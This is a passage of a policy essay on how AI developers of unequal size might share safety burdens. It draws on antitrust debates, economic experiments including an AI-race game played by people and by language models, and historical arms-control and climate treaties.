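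The case is still at an early stage. The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge refused to let the company separate. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

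Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

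Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His suspicion is reasonable, since the combination would let the leading developers set their pace together while regulation raised their rivals' costs. Other current and former enforcers instead doubted that safety work needs an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern.

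Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance. The department and the FTC could also issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But according to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing a test for dangerous biology is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to train the next model.

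Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress could then decide how much more to require of the leader, and followers could at least argue their case in public. Until Congress passes such a law, the leader can lawfully make a sacrifice on its own, including one scaled to its resources. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission for its November delay, though the delay's long-run value depends on whether other developers follow.

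### When an exemption makes the leader more believable

A careless leading developer has a selfish reason to support an audit rule that would bankrupt its smaller rivals. If the rule exempts those rivals, the developer loses that reason but still has to pay for its own audit. A leading developer's support for a rule with this exemption should therefore count as somewhat stronger evidence that it cares about safety.

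A leading developer's support for a rule that exempts smaller firms should not add much to its credibility if the rule places little burden on it, since even a careless firm might then accept the rule for the sake of its reputation. The exemption is also an easy concession when the exempt firms pose no commercial threat. Under Anthropic's June proposal, its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, would have the same duties as Anthropic, and the small developers it would exempt are unlikely to take many of its customers next year.

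An exemption would be more convincing if it covered firms that might overtake the leader. If Anthropic supported a waiting period that bound only itself while a rival two or three months behind kept working, it would risk its own position. The exemption for models that merely catch up exists only in an outline so far, but if it survives in an actual bill, it would therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the $500 million threshold.

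According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could save large developers, including Anthropic, trouble. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft would also let the government ask a judge to block a dangerous model. This power would mostly threaten the leaders, so a company interested only in keeping out competitors would have had little reason to propose it.

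### The danger an exemption leaves uncovered

The more firms a rule exempts, the more it depends on their models being harmless. That assumption is reasonable while dangerous capabilities require enormous training runs, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. It could easily take less time now that AI is speeding up research. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models.

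Exempting a smaller firm from safety work can also weaken the commitments of firms that are not exempt. If the exempt firm builds a dangerous model, OpenAI may be able to use the exit clause in its safety policy, and Anthropic may no longer have to match its more careful competitors.

A better exemption would relieve small firms of the cost of evaluation but still require it. Any developer whose model could help somebody make a biological weapon would need an independent evaluation, even if it had no revenue, but larger developers would pay for most of it. Anthropic's framework already suggests a common industry fund for evaluators and raises the possibility of a threshold based on capability. Regulators would still have to identify dangerous models before release. A small firm that didn't expect to cross the threshold might not test for it, so even exempt firms would need to run a few cheap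 tests and report the results.

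## How people share burdens when resources are unequal

If large developers paid for most of their smaller rivals' evaluations, both sides would have to think the split is fair enough to stick to. Economists and psychologists have long studied such splits by giving people unequal amounts of money and watching who pays for what. In 2026, researchers also published results from races modelled on AI development, one with human players and one with language models.

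### Equal payments and equal shares

Researchers usually study burden-sharing with the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that benefits all of them. *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) used groups of three. Each player starts a round with some points and decides how many to put in the pot. Every point in the pot gives each player half a point, so the group gets back 1.5 points but the contributor gets only half a point. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing, even though they would all do better if they all contributed.

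Suppose one player has 40 points, the other two have 20 each, and they want 36 points in the pot. If they reach that total, each player gets 18 points back, however much each contributed.

| Rule | Rich player pays | Each poor player pays | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 12 | 12 | 46 | 26 |
| Equal shares of wealth (45%) | 18 | 9 | 40 | 29 |
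| Equal final earnings | 25.3 | 5.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

Equal payments resemble an equal-action rule, and equal shares resemble a proportional-burden rule. Equal payments take 60% of each poor player's points but only 30% of the rich player's, yet they leave all three players 6 points better off than if nobody had paid. Under equal shares, each poor player gains 9 points and the rich player gains nothing, so the rich player has a selfish reason to agree to equal payments but not to equal shares.

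### What groups enforced

Reuben and Riedl had 210 students in Amsterdam play this game for ten rounds in fixed groups. In some groups, players could punish each other after each round by giving up one point to take three from another player.

Without punishment, cooperation declined in every type of group. In the last five rounds, rich players who could have given 40 points gave about 4, and their poorer partners gave about 5. With punishment, contributions stayed high, but the amount rich players gave depended on the type of group.

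| Type of group, with punishment | Advantaged player gave | Each other player gave |
|---|---|---|
| All have 20 points | – | 16.2 |
| One has 40 points, but nobody may give more than 20 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| One has 40 points and may give them all | 28.3 | 15.4 |
| All have 20 points, but one gets 50% more from the pot | 14.6 | 12.2 |

The second and third rows are the most useful for comparing rules because the rich player was equally rich in both. When nobody could give more than 20 points, rich and poor players alike punished departures from equal contributions, although the rich player took home almost twice as much. The limit itself didn't force contributions to be equal, since rich players gave only about 15 points. When the rich player could give everything, both rich and poor players punished as if the rich player should contribute about twice as much as the others.

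People's views of what is fair may therefore depend on the form the burden takes. A 60-day wait is the same length for everyone, so developers might see equal waits as fair while still expecting the leader to pay more into a safety fund. This extrapolates far from a result about students and points, but it would explain why people who would never suggest identical taxes find identical pauses natural.

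The groups in the last row did not agree on a rule. Players who benefited more from the pot punished as if everyone should pay the same, while the others punished as if those players should pay double. AI developers could easily disagree in the same way. A follower can argue that the leader has the most to lose from a disaster and should do more to prevent it, and the leader can reply that safety protects everyone. In a questionnaire, 225 students who had not played were also divided over what was fair in unequal groups, so self-interest was not the only source of disagreement.

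The proportional norm also left rich players worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. In the third row, the pot returned about 29.5 points to each player, so the rich player gained roughly 1 point a round and each poor player 14. Subtracting the average cost of giving and receiving punishment left the rich player with a loss of about 4 points a round. Rich players put up with this in a laboratory where they could not leave the group. A leading AI developer has more options, such as lobbying against the rule or withdrawing from a voluntary agreement.

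Rival developers also have no easy, legal way to fine each other, so the groups without punishment are probably the better comparison for today's voluntary commitments. Most people in those groups stopped paying, and the groups settled on neither an equal rule nor a proportional one.

### When inequality helps

Of the seven earlier experiments on unequal starting wealth that Reuben and Riedl list, three found that it lowered contributions, two that it raised them and two that it made no difference. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, offer a possible reason for such mixed results. Players can differ in how productive they are, meaning how much good each point they give does, as well as in how many points they have. Overall welfare was highest when the more productive players were also richer, and cooperation quickly broke down when the richer players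 were less productive. According to Nature Asia, extreme inequality prevented cooperation in their model, but some inequality could be necessary for cooperation when productivity differed, and an online experiment with pairs of players supported this.

In an example with illustrative values from Hauser and colleagues, the richer player gains from full cooperation only if that player is also the more productive one. One player has 75 points and the other has 25. The more productive player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, and we assume the two split the pot equally. If both contribute everything and the rich player is more productive, the pot grows to 175 points and each player gets 87.5, so the rich player gains 12.5. If the poor player is more productive, the pot grows to 145 and each gets 72.5, so the rich player loses 2.5 points and has a reason to stop cooperating.

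For AI, it then matters whose safety work does the most good per dollar. A leading developer can study the newest models before anyone else, which suggests that its work is especially productive and that it could carry a larger burden and still benefit overall. If a smaller developer or an independent laboratory does better research, the leader's money might do more good there, but the leader would need some other reason to give it to them.

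People also need to know how rich the others are. *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich* (Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2019) found that people treated the rich more kindly than the poor when the inequality was hidden. A leading developer could likewise get too much credit for a large safety budget if the public does not know its revenue.

### Rich and poor players facing a shared disaster

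In an ordinary public goods game, every payment does some good. Some AI risks may instead have a threshold, so that taking half the necessary precautions would not prevent half the disaster. Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues studied a game with a threshold in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), with 240 students in Germany.

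Six players started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the account reached €120, but otherwise had a 50% chance of losing it all. In the unequal groups, the computer made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players then made their own choices, three with €28 left and three with €40.

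| | Equal groups that reached the target | Unequal groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Non-binding pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, the drop from five successes to two could easily be chance. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players tended to signal early that they would pay more, and by the end the group had removed much of the inequality. To bring everyone's total to €20, each rich player had to pay €20 over the last seven rounds and each poor player only €8.

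The poor players in this game were poor because they had already paid. They resemble a developer that moved computing power to safety a year before the rule took effect, then faces the same percentage cut as everybody else, with no credit for having moved early. The successful groups seem to have given poor players credit for their earlier payments.

Groups that could make non-binding pledges did better, especially when wealth was unequal. Similar pledges might help AI developers if they name amounts. When a player announced a €20 contribution, the others could work out how much remained to be paid. Other developers can't work out their remaining share of the burden from a chief executive's endorsement of "pacing".

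In *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed by intermediate climate targets* (2011), Manfred Milinski, Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke also put rich and poor players in a simulated climate disaster. The rich made up for missing payments by the poor if the group had to meet an intermediate target as well as the final one. A distant deadline lets everyone wait for somebody else to pay. For a leading developer, a series of dated limits might therefore work better than a single promise to stop at some dangerous level of capability.

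### Taking turns at a costly task

In a volunteer's dilemma, everybody benefits as long as at least one player volunteers, but each would rather someone else did it. The dilemma is asymmetric if volunteering burdens some players more than others.

*Ideal Burden-Sharing in a Heterogeneous Group and the Reality* gives an example in which three players choose 21 times whether to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, all three receive 80 coins. Volunteering costs the strong player 10 coins and each weak player 50.

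| Rule | Strong player volunteers | Each weak player volunteers | Strong player pays | Each weak player pays | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the group | 21 times | Never | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Equal burden | 15 times | 3 times | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Equal contribution | 7 times | 7 times | 70 | 350 | 770 |

Equal contribution is the worst rule for the weak players and creates the largest total burden for the group, because it gives two-thirds of the work to the people who find it hardest. Sharing the burden equally still more than doubles the group's total burden compared with letting the strong player do everything.

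In *Equitable Burden-Sharing in "Take-One-for-the-Team" Situations*, participants who only judged the outcomes of this game preferred equal burdens. Others played it in fixed groups of three for 20 to 30 rounds, with all players choosing at the same time. When volunteering cost the strong player 10 coins and each weak player 50, the strong player volunteered in 67.6% of rounds after the first, close to the 71.4% that equal burdens would require. Each weak player volunteered in 28.1% of those rounds, about twice the 14.3% required. At those rates, the strong player paid an average of 6.8 coins a round and each weak player paid 14.

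The weak players seem to have overpaid because they were unsure what the others would do, not on principle. If nobody volunteered, everyone got nothing, so a weak player sometimes paid just in case. In a further experiment, players chose in turn and could see earlier choices. When the strong player chose first, the weak players' rate was 13%, and strong and weak players paid almost the same, 6.8 and 6.5 coins a round. The evidence that order made the difference is a little weaker than it looks, because when players in that experiment chose simultaneously, the weak players' excess was smaller and could have been chance.

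Weak players were less satisfied when they had done more of the volunteering. In the second experiment, strong players were also less satisfied when they had done too much, so overburdening the leader may also create resentment.

This game fits some safety work well. If one company builds a good test for biological danger and shares it, the others do not have to build their own, and the company that can build such tests most cheaply should probably build them most often. The game is a poor fit for a pause, because one developer's pause does not stop the others from building something dangerous. Where the game does apply, a proportional split seems to require the leader to act first and the followers to see that it has.

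### A race between two people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a race, unlike the games above. It asked pairs of people to imagine that they ran competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

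Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. An unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. But at the end, a winner that had played unsafe could lose all its earnings from the race in a setback. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner that had always played unsafe, and half that for one that had done so half the time. Losers faced no such risk.

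| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe | How often people played unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the highest risk, two players who always chose the unsafe move could expect less than an eighth of what two careful players would get. People still chose the unsafe move more than half the time. They had some reason to, because a tiny lead won the entire prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who made none could expect about 99 points, and the rival fewer than 9.

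The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's original hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and neither did a player's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand by asking each person to choose one of six gambles. They then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The rival's last move best predicted what a player did next. For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position, the odds of switching to an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Falling behind also mattered, but less clearly. After a round in which both played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third.

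The second result, that players who fall behind are more likely to play unsafe, is fragile despite the paper's title. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). A simpler version of the analysis points weakly the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe, possibly because unsafe moves are how players get ahead. Falling behind predicts unsafe play better than measured appetite for risk does, but only because the gambles used to measure that appetite predicted almost nothing.

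### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from people. The table leaves out one Gemini model, whose results fell between those of the other two.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next move |
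|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clearly |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano raced almost exactly as often as people did, but it responded differently to its rival. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best strategy for a pair of players based on expected points, and very different from how people played, since they raced about as much at 90% as at 60%.

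People's play also varied much more than Claude Opus 5's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but every sequence from the model fell into just two. A company's staff might disagree about whether to race, whereas a thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk barely correlated with unsafe play. If a developer let an AI system help decide how fast to go, the instructions might matter more than the system's default behaviour.

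The effect of falling behind was inconsistent. In races with three to five players and no special instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When told to take risks, it played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. GPT-5.4-nano raced about 85% of the time in any position unless told otherwise.

The models may not all have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. A model like that can make a sensible-looking choice without tracking who is winning. The results are better evidence of how differently AI systems can behave in a race than of how any of them would run a company.

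### Burdens that leave the follower further behind

The race with human players suggests that rules that look fair can be dangerous if they widen the gap between leader and follower. In the hypothetical case of leader L and follower F, the gap grew from 180 to 200 days when both gave up the same share of profit. If people who run companies respond as the players did, F would become more tempted to cut corners just as the rule took effect. An expensive flat-rate audit that slowed F down could have the same effect.

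But narrowing the gap should also make the leader more likely to play unsafe, even as it makes the follower less likely to, because the estimate treats the two players alike. A rule that cut L's lead from 180 days to 60 might make F more cautious and L less so. Whether the industry became safer would depend on which of them could do more damage, and the experiment can't settle that because an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it.

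The stronger result, that players copied their rival's last move, gives the leader a more direct way to influence the follower. If the leader can show that it is holding back, the follower may be more willing to do the same. An equal-action rule has an advantage here because the follower can see what the leader does more easily than what the leader gives up.

### Can players stand for companies?

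The race players were online workers, not the students whose use in such experiments often draws objections. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa. The volunteer's dilemma study drew on adults in Japan. The other usual objection, that people play for small sums, does apply. A £2 prize may not make players as cautious, or as greedy, as an executive with billions of dollars at stake.

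Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes of a public goods game in *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* (2008) and found no significant change in cooperation or punishment. Even the higher stakes would be trivial to a company, but the result is some evidence that people do not cooperate only because little money is involved.

Experienced leaders still seem to care about fairness. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. The head of a smaller AI developer might likewise reject a lopsided agreement, even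 if it would leave the company better off than no agreement.

AI companies differ from the players in these experiments in more than the size of their stakes. A company's chief executive answers to investors, who may want to race when the executive does not. Players usually receive their wealth by chance, while the founders of the leading company probably believe they earned their lead and may be less willing to take on a burden for others. Developers can also talk to each other, hire each other's staff and ask governments to change the rules. These differences make the experiments' exact percentages useless for forecasting what developers will do. The players' tendency to copy a rival is more likely to hold for companies, which watch their competitors at least as closely as the players did.

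Neither race compares an equal-action rule with a proportional-burden rule, because all players started level and faced the same restrictions. The human version could test this directly with a small change: one player would start two steps ahead. In half the pairs, both players would sit out one round. In the other half, the leader would sit out two rounds and the follower none. Before each race, the players could promise to play safe and rate how much they believed each other. The researchers could then see which rule made the leader's promise more believable, and whether each player kept their promise.

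## Equal and unequal limits in arms control and climate agreements

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but governments have spent a century negotiating limits from very unequal positions. Their treaties are harder to interpret than a laboratory game because each one happened once and usually for several reasons, but the parties had a great deal to lose.

### Battleships at five to three

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by naming the battleships each power should scrap. His plan called for the United States to scrap about 846,000 tons of ships, many of them still under construction, compared with 583,000 tons for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. The United States would still have kept a much larger fleet than Japan.

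The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924), signed in 1922, set unequal long-term limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. The Americans and British justified their larger shares by pointing out that they had to defend more than one ocean.

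Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage because they doubted they could win a Pacific battle with 60%. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, as a history from the U.S. Naval Institute explains. An American fleet would then have to cross the ocean without a strong base near Japan, so a smaller Japanese fleet would be enough to meet it. Japan was also under pressure. President Harding was ready to threaten a shipbuilding race, and American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables.

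The bargain lasted more than a decade, but some in the Japanese navy always resented it. Vice Admiral Kanji Katō swore that war with America began on the day Japan accepted 60%. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan 69.75% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and a gunman shot him six weeks later.

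In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, called "the discontinuance of the ratio system" his government's basic policy (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). A month earlier, according to the newspaper report *No Ratios* (Papers Past), he had told a Philadelphia audience that the ratio involved "the question of prestige" and that people looked down on Japan as a spoiled child.

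Japan wanted a common upper limit for all three navies, set low enough that Japan would have to scrap ships too. The American delegation offered to cut every fleet by the same proportion. The table applies both proposals to the 1922 limits, using a 20% cut and a common limit of 250,000 tons as examples.

| | 1922 limit | After a 20% cut for everyone | Under a common limit of 250,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
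| United States | 525,000 tons | 420,000 tons | 250,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 252,000 tons | 250,000 tons |

Japan would have had almost the same fleet either way, so its own burden can't have been the main issue. Under the common limit, it would have faced a far smaller American fleet and been recognized as an equal. Firm F would likewise prefer an absolute cap on research compute to a percentage cut that kept it in second place.

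Davis gave the American answer in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, arguing that "equal armaments do not insure equal security", because distance and geography also protect a country. A Japanese navy as large as the American one would have been far stronger than Japan needed to defend itself.

The inequality alone doesn't explain Japan's withdrawal, because Japan had accepted it in 1922 and, in a milder form, in 1930. By 1934, Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaties were driving supporters out of the navy's leadership. Governments had also come to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. The ratio probably mattered most as a grievance that anybody could understand, which made the treaty hard to defend once other reasons for keeping it had weakened.

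### Missile ceilings, unequal and then equal

Half a century later, American politicians objected to a lower limit for their own country. In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. The figures in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* add up to 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38% more. Either side could add launchers on submarines only by dismantling older ones.

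The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both, but launchers were much easier to compare. Senator Henry Jackson complained that the United States was now stuck at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in missile payload, according to a summary published by the U.S. State Department. Senator Hubert Humphrey saw no such weakness in the same forces, citing in the Congressional Record one projection that put the United States ahead and another that put the two arsenals virtually level.

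Only two senators voted against SALT I. The Senate also voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Jackson, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) shows that Jackson described equality in several ways. He sometimes meant equal numbers of launchers and sometimes wanted those numbers adjusted for payload, which left him free to object to whatever treaty came next.

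The next negotiation shows that equal limits can have political value apart from the weapons they permit. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79*, a declassified government history, describes the bargaining in late 1974. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed ceilings of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, this time counting bombers. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, urged President Ford to insist on equal totals "for political reasons", although the United States would have to keep obsolete weapons to reach even 2,200.

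At Vladivostok, Brezhnev offered a compromise. The agreement would allow each country 2,400 launchers, and Ford would write a letter promising to build only 2,200. Ford and Kissinger refused. The two sides settled on 2,400 launchers each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union also dropped its demand to count American nuclear forces based in Europe. Ford insisted on the extra 200 launchers, though his country had little use for them, because he thought Congress and the public would reject a lower limit for the United States.

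He was probably right about a long-term treaty. But the Senate had just approved unequal ceilings for five years, so senators could accept a lower number temporarily. A leading AI developer might similarly agree to do more than its rivals for six months but refuse to do so indefinitely.

The SALT II treaty set equal ceilings, but critics in *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 debate preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, said that it "only appears to be equal". Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, had long thought that equal totals were insufficient without equal limits on payload, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

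The Senate never voted on SALT II because President Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so the invasion explains the treaty's failure better than its terms do. Each country still promised to observe the limits as long as the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. President Reagan abandoned this commitment in May 1986, saying the Soviet Union had cheated. Reciprocity kept the unratified treaty going for several years, but each side judged for itself whether the other had complied, as AI developers do under their exit clauses.

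### Five states that may keep their weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is far more unequal than naval ratios or missile ceilings. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and all members can share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

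The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets no date for its five recognized nuclear-weapon states to fulfill their promise to disarm. The other members could once have threatened to let the treaty lapse, but they gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend it indefinitely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be keeping the promise.

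In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for new talks between the United States and Russia (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

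*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes these failures to regional disputes rather than to the unequal rule. Each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. In 2022, Russia alone blocked agreement after invading Ukraine, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). A privileged member such as Russia can block agreement for reasons that have little to do with the other members' complaints.

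Despite resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal limits, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but many countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had American protection, for example, and a bomb programme is expensive and invites sanctions. An unequal rule that seems unfair can evidently last for half a century if the weaker parties lose little by obeying it.

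A follower in AI would lose more. If a rule allowed only the leader to build models above some level of capability, in return for a promise to restrain itself later, the follower would be giving up its best chance of making money. It should at least ask for a date by which the leader's restraint would begin.

### Kyoto and Paris

In climate policy, the richest party, the United States, demanded that other countries be bound too. In July 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a treaty in Kyoto if it set new emission limits only for rich countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

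The resolution called for "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries within the same period, but it did not require equal cuts. A proportional rule could have met this condition, for example if China had promised to slow the growth of its emissions while the United States reduced its own.

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, set emissions targets for rich countries but none for developing countries, including China and India. Rich countries had to bring their average emissions for 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Their individual targets ranged from a cut of 8% for the European Union and 7% for the United States to an increase of 10% for Iceland. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemptions for developing countries and the harm he expected to the US economy. Canada, which was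 far over its target, withdrew in 2011 and complained that the largest emitters were not bound.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully complied, nine of them by using emissions credits from other countries. But economic collapse had already cut emissions in the former Soviet bloc, and global emissions kept rising.

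The Senate might have rejected Kyoto even if China had accepted a target. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites estimates that the protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. A senator who opposed the expense could object to the exemptions instead, because that objection sounded better. The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that senators were demanding reciprocity on principle.

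The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned the attempt to divide the burden among countries. Every country must submit a plan and update it every five years, but each chooses its own target. This is a procedural equal-action rule, like the one in the White House accord. Nearly every country joined, but the targets are weak. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that even if countries met all of them, the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C, while the agreement aims for well below 2°C.

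Countries chose their own targets under the Paris Agreement but still compared them. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, he complained that China could keep increasing its emissions for years. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A government that opposes climate policy will presumably find some inequality to object to, so Trump's complaint is poor evidence that equal targets would have kept the United States in the agreement.

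### The ozone treaty's ten-year delay

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer handled inequality better than Kyoto did. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had to meet the same limits as everyone else, but ten years later. In 1990, the parties added a fund through which richer countries paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

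Rich countries had to end nearly all production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The gap was longer than ten years because rich countries had brought their own deadline forward. Both groups met the main deadlines, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. A drawback of the delay was that the first limit on developing countries' CFC use, in 1999, was based on their average use in 1995–97, so a country that used more in those years started with a higher allowance.

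The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from its limits with no end date, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave them a delay with a set end date. Under the Montreal Protocol, a rich country could therefore tell its voters that every country would eventually face the same limits. Setting dates for each step also seems to help in laboratory games about climate change.

Yet the ozone problem was also much easier. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and few countries made CFCs. Sunstein cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about $1.3 trillion. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use the economist's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good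 to provide it whatever others do. The United States was in that position on ozone but, by Sunstein's figures, far from it on climate.

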